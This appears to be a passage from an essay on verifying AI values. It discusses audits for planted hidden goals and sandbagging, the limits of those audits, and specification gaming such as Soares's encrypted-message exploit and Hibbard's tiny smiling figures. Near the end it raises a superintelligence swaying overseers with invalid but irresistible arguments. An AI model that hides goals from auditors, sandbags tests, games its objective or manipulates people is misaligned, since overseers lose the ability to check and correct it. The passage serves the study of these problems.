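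Audits can measure how good the tools are. One group of researchers can give a model a hidden goal and ask another group to find it. Because the first group knows the goal, it can check the second group's answer, which is impossible with a goal that arose by accident. Marks and colleagues published "Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives" in 2025. Later that year, "Auditing Games for Sandbagging" examined sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could.

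If auditors had a good record in such audits, a clean result would justify considerable confidence without a proof. Suppose that auditors find nine out of ten planted goals and never report one that isn't there. If the developers thought there was a 20% chance of a hidden goal, a clean audit would lower that estimate to about 2.4%. Goertzel had this kind of evidence in mind when he proposed to study early systems experimentally.

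The figure would apply to ordinary models only if accidental goals were about as easy to find as planted ones. They might be harder to find, since people can usually describe a planted goal in a sentence. The result also depends heavily on what the auditors may examine. A team that can search a model's training data and inner workings has many more chances to find the goal than one that can only talk to the model, and an outside inspector may well be limited to talking. Hubinger and colleagues also worried that any such method requires the searcher to be better at finding problems than the system is at hiding them.

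Researchers still lack a theory that predicts what values a given course of training will produce. Britain's AI Security Institute says that without one, developers work by trial and error, "hoping the attractor we hit is the one we want", where an attractor is a state that training tends to settle into. Nobody has verified values produced this way, but the institute lists the missing theory as a research problem, which suggests it thinks the problem can be solved.

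### The matching gap in specified goals

Supporters of taught values had good grounds to reply that specified goals could not pass this test either, because an engineer can read a specified goal without learning whether it captures what its author meant.

Hibbard came close to stating the difficulty on 30 May 2003. He argued that SIAI had escaped Yudkowsky's objection only by not defining its own highest goal in terms of anything observable, so that designers could interpret the goal as they liked. If designers define the goal in observable terms, a powerful AI may satisfy the definition in a way they would hate, but if they leave it vague, nobody can check whether the AI is following it.

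Soares conceded most of this in 2015, in a section arguing that people cannot write down valuable goals directly. His main example came from the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber, who had suggested that curiosity and creativity could come from the single precise goal of seeking observations with patterns that the agent does not yet know but can learn quickly. Scientists and artists do something like that, but Soares pointed out that a powerful agent could satisfy the goal much better by building a machine that produces encrypted messages, watching a long stream of them, and then showing itself the key. The messages would look like nonsense until the key revealed the pattern in all of them at once, and the agent could repeat this forever.

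Nothing in Schmidhuber's goal is hidden, but Soares argued that the best way to satisfy a goal tends to be an extreme case that its author never considered. He concluded that the fit between a formal goal and a good outcome is "difficult to achieve and difficult to verify". His example was the machine that Hibbard proposed in 2001, whose reward depends on the number of things that look like happy people, not on their size or whether they matter morally. With a tonne of material, the machine could make 14 figures weighing 70 kilograms each, or a million weighing a gram each. Making more figures earns more reward, so the machine makes them as small as it can.

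Designers can't reliably find such cases by thinking harder. In 2002 Bird and Layzell reported using an evolutionary program to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regularly repeating signal. In a simulation containing everything the designers thought relevant, the program would have produced an ordinary oscillator. On real hardware, it satisfied the same precise goal with a circuit that used the tracks on the circuit board as a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby machines.

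Mathematical proof does not close this gap, since it shows only that a system meets its specification. A procedure such as Coherent Extrapolated Volition only moves the problem. Soares considered an AI that looks for moral arguments its operators would accept after reflection. The AI would have to use only valid arguments, and the natural way to check whether an argument is valid is to show it to careful people. But a superintelligence could find an invalid argument that is almost irresistible, and the people it persuades will call it valid.

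Neither side could verify that its AI would have good values. Someone who specifies a goal knows what it is but not whether achieving it would be good, while someone who trains a system does not know what the system's goal is. Specifying a goal has a practical advantage, because other people can criticise a written goal before anybody builds the machine, as Soares did with Schmidhuber's proposal. Nobody can read a trained network in that way. Critics may still miss a fault, however, so a goal that survives their criticism is not thereby shown to be good.

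Yudkowsky's approach would have kept this advantage only if the machine actually pursued the written goal, which it might in a system that people design piece by piece. When developers write down a goal and then train a network to follow it, the written goal may not match what they meant, and the network may not have learned the goal as written.
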